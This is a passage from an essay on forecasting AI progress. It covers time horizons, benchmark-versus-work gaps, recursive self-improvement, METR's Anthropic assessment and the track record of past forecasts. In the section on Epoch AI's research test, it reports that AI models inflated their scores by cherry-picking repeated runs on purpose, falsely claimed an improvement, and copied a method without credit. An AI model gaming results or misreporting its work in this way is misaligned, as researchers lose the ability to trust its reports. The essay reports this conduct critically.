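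Their curves predicted success on tasks held back from the fitting better than METR's did, by all 12 of their measures. Most of the improvement was for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, which are mainly from the GPT-4 era. For the strongest models, the methods gave almost the same curves, so this correction doesn't explain away the growth since 2025.

They also estimated each model's ability without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these scores nearly matched those on METR's chart, so METR's straight line may track a real ability fairly well even where the hours are misleading. Nguyen and Fithian don't challenge the exponential growth, but they see no guarantee that tasks longer than about 30 hours will get harder at the same rate. If difficulty flattens again somewhere above a day, a small improvement in ability could lengthen the horizon from days to weeks. If difficulty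 rises steeply, AI could improve a lot while its horizon hardly changes.

In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) doubts that any measure can settle how fast AI is improving. A degree Celsius is the same size anywhere on the scale, but no scale of AI ability has units of a constant size. A small rise in a benchmark score could reflect a large gain in what an AI can do, or the reverse. Scores can usually show which of two models is better, but they can't show how much better, which a claim about exponential growth or a plateau requires.

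The same progress can look exponential, steady or close to finished, depending on the scale. Take a model with a 15-minute horizon, a doubling time of 3.6 months, and a success curve as steep as GPT-5's:

| Months | Time horizon | Doublings so far | Success on four-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 minutes | 0 | 9% |
| 7 | 1 hour | 2 | 24% |
| 14 | 4 hours | 4 | 50% |
| 22 | 16 hours | 6 | 76% |
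| 29 | 64 hours | 8 | 91% |

Progress measured by the success rate in the last column slows after the first 14 months, because the rate can't exceed 100%, but progress measured by the horizon speeds up throughout.

Real measures disagree in this way too. OpenAI's recent models broke the earlier trend in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, but not the trend on two indices of overall ability. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's suggestion that the gap arises because models differ in how much they benefit from writing longer answers. If so, a model could predict text much better without doing much better on tests that let it think at length.

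Lewis's argument counts against confident claims about speed, including the claim that ability grows tenfold a year. It matters less for detecting a complete stall. If new models were no better than old ones at anything, the line would be flat on every scale, and we could notice this just by knowing which of two models is better. No such stall has happened so far. But a gradual slowdown could look like steady progress on one scale and a plateau on another, so people could argue about it for years.

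### Task lengths inside OpenAI and Google

METR measures time horizons on tidy, self-contained tasks. Naam found 33-fold and 41-fold gaps between benchmarks and real work at OpenAI and Google when comparing the same models. The gaps are larger for the best models available. On 1 September, benchmark scores implied an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, which Naam says is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

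The 26.7-hour figure is extrapolated from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general index of AI ability. In November, METR measured a horizon of up to 27 hours at 50% success. If the 80% horizon is still about five and a half times shorter, as it was for GPT-5, it would be about five hours, which is 25 times OpenAI's 12 minutes rather than 133 times. Naam's argument is therefore stronger against extrapolations from METR's chart than against the chart itself.

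The gap is probably smaller again at 50% success. Udinmwen reported that OpenAI's agents succeeded on 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks, which suggests a 50% horizon of two or three hours on that work, about a tenth of METR's figure. The success rate on real work seems to start lower than on benchmarks and fall more slowly as tasks get longer. We would expect this if agents often fail for reasons unrelated to length, such as an unclear request or a missing password.

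Naam added replies to three objections: that Epoch's index may not be the ideal measure, that Anthropic may simply be far ahead, and that some real tasks may be impossible. Impossible tasks could account for a large part of the gap. If nobody could complete 15% of the requests as written, an agent would have to complete 94% of the others to succeed on 80% overall. With a curve like GPT-5's, the 94% horizon is about five and a half times shorter than the 80% horizon. Impossible tasks could explain the whole 33-fold gap only if they made up close to a fifth of requests, since at 20% an agent would have to complete every one of the others.

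It is harder to tell whether Anthropic is far ahead, because it hasn't published comparable figures. METR examined Anthropic's internal data in the autumn, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Naam calls this irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress soon.

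METR agrees with much of the criticism about levels, since its own study of open-source projects showed that passing a test isn't the same as doing a job well. Epoch AI found the same problem when Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks that Epoch's employees do. None of the models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

METR's main reply is that it found similar exponential trends, with different starting levels, when it estimated time horizons in other fields. A 25-fold gap is less than five doublings, so if real work follows the same pattern, AI would reach today's benchmark level on real work in about 17 months at the current rate. But how long a task takes people doesn't always predict how well AI will do on it. Nguyen and Fithian note that it was a poor predictor on video-understanding tasks, and that Mertens and colleagues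 found the same across a broad range of paid work. A time horizon may not mean much in those fields, whatever its trend.

The 17-month estimate would be far too optimistic if the gap is growing, as Naam says. But his four months of OpenAI data cover barely more than one doubling at METR's rate, so a few unusual projects could hide the growth in the time horizon. Employees may also have started giving agents messier work as the agents improved, which would hold down the success rate even at the same task length. OpenAI could check this by keeping a fixed sample of real requests from 2026 and giving it to each new model. If the 80% horizon on that sample were still about 12 minutes at the end of 2027, after another year of rapid growth on benchmarks, Naam would be right that the benchmarks had stopped measuring progress at real work.

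## Whether AI can speed up its own development

Extrapolations of the time horizon assume that growth continues at its recent rate. If AI takes over the research that produces better AI, that rate could rise, because each improvement would speed up the search for the next one. This recursive self-improvement could take AI from human level to far beyond it within a few years. It would also make the date of superintelligence harder to predict, because a small difference in how much each improvement speeds up the next would greatly change how long the process takes.

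### A simple model of the feedback

Suppose AI does all the research, using a fixed number of chips. When AI becomes twice as efficient, the same chips do twice as much research each month. But the easiest improvements come first, so later ones take more work. Let *r* be the number of times efficiency doubles whenever the total research effort so far doubles.

For efficiency to double once, total effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*). The next doubling therefore needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much work as the last one, but AI now works twice as fast. So each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/*r* − 1), times as long as the one before. If the first takes a year, the results are:

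| *r* | First three doublings | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold gain) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12, 24 and 48 months | About 1,000 years |
| 1 | 12, 12 and 12 months | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 12, 10.7 and 9.5 months | 6.3 years |
| 2 | 12, 8.5 and 6 months | 3.3 years |

Progress speeds up if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below. If *r* is 2, the formula gives infinitely many doublings in 41 months, which no real process could achieve. Efficiency has physical limits, and *r* should fall as AI approaches them.

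If *r* is below 1, a runaway acceleration is ruled out, but progress needn't stall, because the supply of chips isn't fixed in practice. If *r* is 0.5 and the computing power available for research doubles every year, efficiency eventually doubles every year too. AI could still reach superintelligence that way, but it would take longer.

### Estimates of *r*

Researchers can estimate *r* by comparing past gains in efficiency with the growth of research effort. If the computation needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months, efficiency doubles 1.5 times a year. If total research effort doubled every year, *r* would be 1.5. If effort tripled, *r* would be 0.95, and if it quadrupled, 0.75. Nobody knows which figure is right, because it isn't clear how to add up researchers, their skill and the experiments they run.

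Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, used values of *r* from 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2. At the lowest value, the first three doublings would take 12, 34 and 96 months. At the highest, they would take about 12, 7 and 4 months. Current estimates lean slightly towards acceleration but don't rule out a slowdown.

### Whether experiments hold AI back

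AI researchers have to test their ideas by training models, and thinking faster doesn't give them more chips for training. *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* (Linch, 2026) compares this to the Manhattan Project. If the physicists at Los Alamos had thought twice as fast, they would not have had a bomb in half the time, because they still needed uranium and plutonium from factories elsewhere.

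The objection greatly changes the model's results. Suppose that research labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, so research speed is proportional to the square root of their product. Doubling the labour alone then speeds up research by only 41%. Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/*r* − 1/2) times as long as the last, so progress speeds up only if *r* is above 2. With *r* at 1.2, the first three doublings would take 12, 15 and 19 months instead of getting shorter.

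But more efficient AI can also reduce the computation that experiments need. If a new method trains the same model with half the computation, researchers can run twice as many tests on the same chips, and *r* again only has to exceed 1. This helps less if researchers have to test ideas on models as large as the newest ones, which may be necessary because some methods that work on small models fail on large ones. If every useful experiment needed a fixed amount of computation, extra AI researchers would have to wait for chips.

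### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most direct evidence that the feedback has begun comes from inside Anthropic. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about 15 interviews and examined data on benchmark scores, training computation, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of AI models.

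METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measurement behind this is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

| Basis of the estimate | Speed of progress compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
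| Other ways of analysing the same scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About twice, though 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise it |

METR offers two explanations for why the figure is lower when all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

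The estimate also depends on when the faster trend began. In Anthropic's figures from the spring, the speed-up was 1.86-fold if it began with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.28-fold if it began with the next version, Opus 4.6. Data on unreleased models strengthened the case for a faster trend. Mowshowitz accepts that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos model, with no change in the rate before or after. He thinks that reading no longer fits once the internal models are included.

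METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this estimate substantially uncertain and thinks other factors influenced the acceleration in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training computation isn't the explanation. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

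Outsiders cannot check most of this because Anthropic redacted what it called "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks, which matters for judging whether scarce computing power will end the acceleration. One reason to take METR's judgement seriously is that, according to Mowshowitz, its team had not expected to find much acceleration.

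Google has not reported anything similar. The forecasting company FutureSearch notes that the documentation for Gemini 4 Argon lists Google's thresholds for automating and accelerating AI research as not reached. FutureSearch estimates about a 30% chance that Google will report crossing one by late 2027.

### From faster researchers to faster progress

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than that. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. The calculation has three steps:

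1. AI mainly speeds up the improvement of algorithms, not the growth of training computation. Suppose the two have contributed equally to effective compute. If overall progress doubles while computation grows at its old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast, because 3 + 1 is twice 1 + 1. Cotra allows for uncertainty and uses a range of two to three times.
2. Better algorithms need both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, labour must grow by the square of the speed-up, which is four to nine times.
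3. Faster research uses up easy ideas faster, so after several months AI has to help even more to keep up the pace. This brings the figure to perhaps ten times.

Cotra compares a tenfold speed-up to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes for everyone else. This would speed up research more than giving each researcher nine assistants, because the assistants would get in one another's way.

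Her estimate is close to the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic's staff informally report, but the agreement is weak evidence for either number. The second step alone would give eight to 27 times if experiments mattered twice as much as labour. People are also poor judges of how much AI helps them. In METR's trial in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools, yet believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. The tools are far better now, but people's impressions of how much faster they work are no more reliable.

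Counts of activity have a similar weakness. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer at Anthropic added eight times as much code a day to the company's software as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since more code isn't necessarily better code. The company has also begun to publish how much of its research is done by AI. Campbell (2026) reported the first figure in September, in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, when people still led most of the work.

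OpenAI's figures suggest a smaller effect than Cotra's. In September, OpenAI said that its agents did three days' work for every day its human researchers did, as Kahn reported in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026). If all that work were equally valuable, OpenAI would have four times the labour of its researchers alone. By Cotra's formula, algorithms would then improve twice as fast and overall progress would be 1.5 times as fast. The effect could be smaller, because agents may do the easier work. OpenAI expects progress to lag behind its measures of coding and experiments, because research has many possible bottlenecks.

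### Asking AI to make a discovery

Epoch AI tested whether AI could do a piece of AI research from start to finish (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of graphics-chip time. Each model had to invent a new method for the later stages of training and show that it beat a strong existing one. Epoch compared the results with a method that people had recently published, in which a model teaches itself from its own mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper on that method or had internet access.

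GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading. But its method made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15% when Epoch compared scores after similar amounts of time. GPT-5.6 Sol also seems to have copied earlier techniques. Claude Fable 5's method failed to improve performance, despite the model's claim that it had.

Both models made their results look better by repeating almost identical training runs and keeping the best scores. If scores vary randomly by about one point from run to run, the best of ten identical runs will score, on average, about 1.5 points above the true level, even if the method is useless. The models' working notes show that they knew this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 wrote that some runs were "purely to fish for better checkpoints". A researcher who uses such a model has to check everything it reports, which uses up some of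 the time the model saved.

Newer models did better, helped by what they had memorized in training. GPT-6 Astra had probably seen the human paper in training, and it got the highest score by partly rebuilding the paper's method without crediting the source. It still didn't match the original result, so carrying out a known idea well was difficult, in addition to coming up with it.

The comparison is unfair to AI in one respect, because Epoch chose a method that had worked well enough to publish, and most ideas that human researchers try don't. A fairer test would give several human teams the same task and the same 3,000 hours. Still, the result agrees with *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, which reports a test of agents on the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing power for each. They did all the engineering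 without help, but the papers' authors rejected both results. The test's designers warn that most evaluations of AI research use narrow tasks with easily verified answers, which leave out much of what researchers do.

### Ord's doubt about coding

Toby Ord thinks coding may not be the bottleneck in AI research, and that progress may flatten even if AI automates it.

If researchers spend half their time writing code and AI makes that part instant, they can work at most twice as fast. If AI can instantly do 80% of their work, including the coding, the limit is five times. To work ten times as fast, they would need AI to do at least 90% of their work almost instantly. That seems hard to achieve, given that AI had trouble with ideas, execution and honest reporting in the Epoch test.

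Several explanations could reconcile the two. Anthropic's unreleased models may be much better than the ones Epoch tested, and the company can run them on far more computing power. Good researchers may need to spend only a small part of their day on the decisions that AI handles badly. The true speed-up may also be nearer the bottom of METR's range, or come more from causes other than AI. The public evidence isn't enough to tell which of these explanations is right.

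If Ord is right about the bottleneck, the acceleration would level off. Automating coding gives a large gain only once, and because ideas keep getting harder to find, a fixed fivefold speed-up can't sustain faster progress for long. The rate of progress would drift back towards its old level unless AI kept taking over more of the work or chips became more plentiful. AI would still improve, and might still reach superintelligence, but without a runaway acceleration.

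### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is the best-known forecast built on this feedback. It tells the story of a company that automates coding and then reaches superintelligence over the course of 2027. It was a scenario rather than its authors' average expectation. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, put even odds on AGI by 2028 at the time, and the team's dates then moved later during 2025 before moving sharply earlier:

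| Date of forecast | Forecast |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | Kokotajlo: even odds of an automated coder by late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo: even odds of an automated coder by mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo: even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 |
| November 2026 | All the authors: a superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027 |

An automated coder is AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. A superhuman AI researcher is a harder milestone, reached roughly when a company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human researchers without AI. The later forecasts therefore moved by more than the difference in their dates.

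*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) explains the change in April. Kokotajlo had shortened his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to four, which saves 15 months over ten doublings. Because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him, he had also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, which saves another six months at four months per doubling. The shorter doubling time came largely from new measurements, but the lower requirement was a judgement about what the measurements mean.

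The team's model estimates how much effective compute it will take to automate coding and projects when developers will reach it, allowing for AI speeding up research along the way. The team originally based the compute estimate on time horizons. By August, they thought this had huge weaknesses, since nobody knows what time horizon would be enough, or whether any would. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) preferred coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. They subtract one, because an uplift of one means no help, and extrapolate the rest. If uplift were three today and the excess over one doubled every six months, uplift would be five after six months, nine after a year and 17 after 18 months.

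METR's assessment then overturned the August forecast. If AI caused 80% of a roughly twofold acceleration, AI alone had made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Even the most aggressive version of the model had given that less than a 4% chance of happening by November. Lifland and colleagues responded with several new estimates of when a superhuman AI researcher will arrive:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
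| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste, its skill at choosing what to try | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's reports of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend how much uplift each further point on the capabilities index brings | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the model's runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

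The team also gave a 35–65% chance that, before 2028, AI will be able to do all office work and outperform top experts at virtually everything. All these forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development much.

The methods agree fairly well, but most rely on Anthropic's data or on reports from its staff, so an error in those sources would move several results in the same direction. The last method keeps only the rare runs in which AI sped up research far sooner than the model predicted. When the team also required those runs to match a slower 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the predicted date moved later.

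There is a general problem with moving a forecast so far because of one surprising measurement. Suppose a forecaster gives a 4% chance to a speed-up as large as 1.7, and thinks METR would report such a speed-up half the time if it were real and a tenth of the time if it weren't. METR's report should then raise that probability to only about 17%. A forecaster with the same view of METR who started at 20% should end at about 56%. So how far to move depends on how much anyone should have trusted the old model, and the authors haven't settled why it went wrong.

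*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measured progress had been about 65% as fast as the team's earlier AI 2027 scenario predicted, and Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised this to about 75%. Yet in November the team said that AI's speedup of research was five months ahead of the scenario. Both can be true, since AI could be less capable than the scenario predicted but more useful to researchers. The case for 2027 therefore rests mainly on the acceleration continuing.

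The next year of data should help show whether AI can speed up its own development. If the feedback is strong and nobody slows it down, Anthropic's pace should rise well above twice its old rate during 2027. If AI has only automated the easy part of research, the pace should fall back. A steady twofold rate would be harder to interpret because, by Cotra's reasoning, AI would have to contribute more and more just to sustain it.

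## How well past forecasts got the endpoint, the date and the pathway

In 1967 the American futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations that they considered very likely before the end of the century. Albright had eight experts from industry and universities score the list for *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002). They judged about 45 of the 100 forecasts accurate.

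In *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016), experts gave their highest ratings to the forecasts of cheap worldwide communication, widespread business use of computers, satellite broadcasts to homes, and many uses of lasers. The four worst forecasts were of human hibernation for hours or days, human hibernation for months or years, mining with nuclear explosives, and cheap defences against ballistic missiles.

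Kahn and Wiener were far too confident. Muehlhauser thinks they expected 90–95% of the list to come true, though he accepts their wording is ambiguous. Untrained people are less overconfident on general knowledge questions. When they say they are 90% sure of an answer to a fairly hard question, they are right 70–80% of the time.

Many of the failed forecasts predicted endpoints that never came. In *The future is not what it used to be*, the economist John Kay (1998) looks back at the forecasts that Kahn's institute made in the 1960s and notes that people still didn't mine the oceans or live in undersea colonies. Automated grocery shops were feasible, but customers didn't want them. He thinks that someone who had projected the pace of progress from 1966 would have expected far too much in materials, transport and medicine, and too little only in electronics.

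About 80% of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts in computing and communication were correct, according to Albright's *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, and no other field did better than 50%. Albright attributes the higher accuracy in computing and communication to steady trends. Cheaper computing lets more people experiment, and their work makes it cheaper still.

This is mildly encouraging for forecasts of AI, which depends on the same falling costs. But businesses already had computers in 1967, so the prediction that they would buy many more could come true without a new kind of machine, whereas superintelligence would have to do things no machine has ever done.

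### Wrong endpoints and wrong dates

Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, checked separately whether events happened and when. The forecasts came from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000, and each looked at least ten years ahead. Mullins counted a forecast as on time if its error was no more than 30% of the distance it looked ahead, so a 20-year forecast could be six years out. Adding up the results for each forecasting method, without 12 extreme cases, gives:

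| Result by 2018 | Forecasts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Happened roughly on time | 152 | 36% |
| Happened, but too early or too late | 84 | 20% |
| Had not happened | 187 | 44% |

More forecasts came true eventually than came true on time, but this was inevitable because the first group includes the second. Comparing the two kinds of failure is more useful. The number of forecast events that did not happen was more than twice the number that happened at the wrong time. When an event did happen, the forecast date was roughly right 64% of the time. These results therefore don't support the idea that endpoints are easier to predict.

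They don't refute it either, because the forecasts were very mixed. Nearly a third were about population, and many gave a number for a particular year, which is a different kind of endpoint from a new machine. Of the 128 technology forecasts, 47 (37%) came true on time. Some of the 187 events that hadn't happened may still happen. Yudkowsky and Soares predict only that superintelligence will come eventually, which is easier to get right than a prediction with a date.

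Forecasts for dates more than 20 years away were right about as often as forecasts for dates ten years away (37% and 34%), while random guessing would have been right about 21% of the time. But the longer forecasts had more room for error, because the 30% rule gives a 30-year forecast an 18-year window and a ten-year forecast only a six-year window.

Mullins also found that forecasts were as likely to be too late as too early, but that comparison includes only events that happened. It would leave out a 1967 forecast of human hibernation by 2000, even though hibernation still hadn't happened by 2018, making the forecast at least 18 years too early. Forecasters were therefore more over-optimistic than the averages suggest.

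Studies disagree about whether experts are good at predicting endpoints. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues concluded in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (2013) that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen, and quantitative methods are best at predicting when. But in Mullins's data, only 19 of 58 forecasts based on expert opinion came true at all, compared with 52 of 78 that extended numerical trends. However, nearly all those expert forecasts came from one 1964 report, whose contributors may just have chosen difficult subjects.

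No one has found a reliable way to adjust forecasting scores for the difficulty of the predictions. A forecaster who predicts that people will still use roads in 2050 will score better than an equally skilled one who predicts a cure for cancer. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* found that every large study of long-range forecasts had serious limitations. The scores are good evidence that confident forecasters often get endpoints wrong, but weak evidence for any exact success rate.

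### Endpoints that kept receding

About every five years since 1971, Japan's government has asked large groups of experts when they expect particular technologies to arrive. The surveys use the Delphi method, in which experts answer a questionnaire, see a summary of everyone's answers, and answer again, so their opinions tend to converge. *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?* (Yokoo, 2011) reports that about 70% of the developments in the first five surveys had come true at least partly by the end of 2009.

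Most of that 70% had come true only partly. Institute for Future Engineering's *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011) gives the results about 20 years after each survey:

| Survey | Fully realised | Partly realised | Not realised |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (1971) | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| Second (1977) | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| Third (1982) | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| Fourth (1987) | 16% | 55% | 29% |
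| Fifth (1992) | 10% | 58% | 32% |

The surveys looked about 30 years ahead, so some of these developments weren't due yet. But the judges could be generous. The 1992 experts expected AI that mimics the brain's thought process in 2017, and the judges decided it had partly arrived by 2009, 13 years before ChatGPT.

Older surveys had a larger share of developments that had fully come true, but about 30% of developments remained completely unrealised. Yokoo concludes that these were impossible within a few decades or that people no longer needed them. So an endpoint that is late may never arrive, although four decades is a short time to test whether something will eventually happen.

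Drugs or other methods to stop cancer from spreading are a good example of a receding endpoint. For more than thirty years, experts predicted that a practical method was roughly 15 to 20 years away. In 1977 they expected one in 1993. In 1982 they said 1999 or 2003, in 1987 2002 or 2005, and in 1992 2007 or 2011. In the ninth survey, in 2009, they said 2023.

NISTEP, the Japanese government institute that ran the 1992 survey, also listed a permanently staffed moon base and a room-temperature superconductor among the developments expected by 2020, but neither had arrived by then.

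Other developments came earlier than forecast. Just before the announcement of Dolly the sheep in February 1997, experts expected scientists to clone livestock from body cells in 2015. Yokoo explains that a Delphi survey reports the middle answer, so it can hide the forecasts of a few people who foresee a breakthrough.

Some endpoints predicted in the surveys also arrived by an unexpected pathway. In 1971 the experts predicted a worldwide network for booking travel and hotels by 1980. People now book travel this way, though the predicted date was too early and the experts did not foresee the internet by name. In 1992 they expected almost every country to have joined ISDN, an international digital telephone network, by 2004. That prediction failed because another technology took ISDN's place, but people still got the worldwide connection, as we would expect from Bostrom's conjecture about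 capabilities.

### Why the Wright brothers are poor evidence

People who expect superintelligence often point to sceptics who turned out to be wrong. In 1903 the *New York Times* suggested that inventing a useful flying machine might take one million to ten million years. The Wright brothers flew about ten weeks later. *If Anyone Builds It* uses this example and adds that Wilbur Wright had guessed two years earlier that flight would take a thousand years.

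People repeat this example because the sceptic was wrong, so it doesn't show how often sceptics are wrong. Suppose a newspaper calls 100 proposed inventions impossible, and 45 of them arrive. The newspaper was right about the other 55, but people will remember and repeat the 45 mistakes, because they don't write histories of inventions that never arrived, such as human hibernation. Someone who reads only the famous quotations will conclude that sceptics are always wrong.

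A broader sample shows no such advantage for optimists. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared Americans' predictions from those years with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true. Predictions that things would stay the same were about as accurate as predictions of change, and experts did little better than anyone else. Success rates ranged from 18% for housing to 78% for the best field, according to O'Reilly's *12.4 Learning from Past Forecasts and Assessments*.

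Wilbur Wright's mistake is still useful evidence that experts can get dates badly wrong. He knew as much about flying machines as anyone alive and had every reason to think about the question, yet he was wrong by nearly a thousand years about something he was about to do himself. A researcher who says that superintelligence is decades away could be just as wrong, and so could one who says it is two years away.

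### How forecasts of AI have moved

For decades, forecasts of human-level AI looked a lot like the forecasts of cancer drugs in Japan's surveys. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third said it was 15 to 25 years away, and experts' dates were much like other people's. Many of the dates had already passed. Someone who knew only this pattern could reasonably have ignored the next prediction.

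The pattern has since broken. In 2021, users of Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts, expected the first "truly general AI" in 2049, 28 years away. In 2022 they expected it in 2037, and in 2023 in 2033, ten years away. If the old pattern had continued, the date would have moved two years later between 2021 and 2023 instead of 16 years earlier.

The change shows that recent progress surprised forecasters, but it doesn't show that their new date is right. They might have reacted too slowly at first, or overreacted to ChatGPT. People who expect their estimate to keep getting earlier should make it earlier now, because they have no reason to wait for news they already expect.

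Forecasters have also been too pessimistic about particular achievements. Superforecasters, who have excellent records in forecasting tournaments, often beat specialists at predicting events. *If Anyone Builds It* reports that they gave AI only a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. AI reached that standard in July 2025.

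One miss like this doesn't show that superforecasters forecast badly. If they give 2.3% to many unrelated events, about one in 43 should happen. The fact that several groups of forecasters were wrong in the same direction is more worrying, because bad luck should make forecasts too early about as often as too late. But Kokotajlo's expected dates moved later after 2023, so not everyone was too cautious.

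Surveys of AI researchers give an even clearer picture of how hard the pathway is to predict. In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues asked 352 researchers when AI would match people at various tasks. The middle answers put some of the tasks in the wrong order:

| Task | When researchers expected it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Folding laundry as well as shop staff | About 2022 | Robots still struggle with household chores |
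| Writing a very good school essay | 2026 | Chatbots could do it by 2023 |
| Proving a theorem worthy of a top mathematics journal | About 2060 | AI did it by 2026 |

The researchers expected AI to fold laundry nearly 40 years before it could do mathematical research, but it did mathematical research first. They underestimated how much text and automatic checking would help in training AI, and they expected robots to learn to handle cloth more easily than they did. Anyone who waited for robots to fold shirts before worrying about AI research would have started worrying too late.

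### How Bio Anchors estimated a date

The most detailed attempt to date human-level AI before ChatGPT was Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, known as Bio Anchors. Cotra then worked at Open Philanthropy. The method had three steps:

1. Estimate how much computation it would take to train human-level AI. Cotra used several comparisons with biology, which she called anchors. One started from the computation done by a human brain. Another counted the computation in all the animal brains in evolutionary history, which came to 10⁴⁵ operations and consisted almost entirely of the brains of tiny worms.
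2. Estimate how fast effective compute would grow, from spending on computers, the falling price of computation, and better algorithms.
3. Work out when the growing supply would meet the requirement.

The median date in Cotra's Bio Anchors report was in the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* argues that this now looks about twenty years too late, although many of the report's assumptions held up well. Cotra expected companies to build enormous data centres and AI to improve as they did so, years before most people took either idea seriously.

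The main mistake was the rate of algorithmic progress. Bio Anchors assumed that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, but they improved by about 200%. John Crox compared the forecast with Epoch AI's measurements in 2025:

| | Bio Anchors | Epoch AI's figures |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in computation for training | About 2.8-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Yearly gain from better algorithms | 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold |
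| Yearly growth in effective compute | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |
| Time to grow a trillionfold | 22 years | 12 years |

The 2.8-fold figure follows from the other two in its column. The last row matters because Astral Codex Ten puts the distance from the AI of 2020 to human-level AI at about twelve orders of magnitude, or a factor of a trillion. If effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, the number of years needed, *n*, satisfies 3.6ⁿ = 10¹², so *n* = 12 ÷ log₁₀ 3.6. That is about 22 years, which leads to 2042 when counted from 2020. At 10.7-fold a year, it takes about 12 years, which leads to 2032. The full model was more complicated and gave a later date than this simple calculation.

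Correcting only the rate of algorithmic progress would have reduced the 22 years to 13. Cotra's main source was a study of six image-recognition programs, which found that the computation needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months, a gain of about 68% a year. She lowered this to 30% because researchers can improve faster on a narrow test than on general ability. Using the study's figure would have given 18 years. So about four of the nine years' difference came from her lowering the figure, and the other five from the study's figure being too low.

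Later research found that the speed of algorithmic progress varies about tenfold between tasks. Progress is slow on tasks where researchers have already found the easy improvements, such as the image test. Cotra had warned readers that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other part of the model.

### The dispute over what went wrong

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, thinks the failure of Cotra's forecast is encouraging for forecasting. Putting Epoch AI's growth rates into Tom Davidson's updated version of the model moves the forecast date for human-level AI to 2030. In his view, Cotra asked the right questions, and better data on one or two of them would have given a date that looks reasonable six years later.

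That is weaker support than it seems, because human-level AI hasn't arrived and the 2030 date so far agrees only with other people's forecasts. Those forecasters have also seen the same fast growth in computing power. If human-level AI turns out to need far more computation than any of the anchors suggest, the corrected model will have been wrong too.

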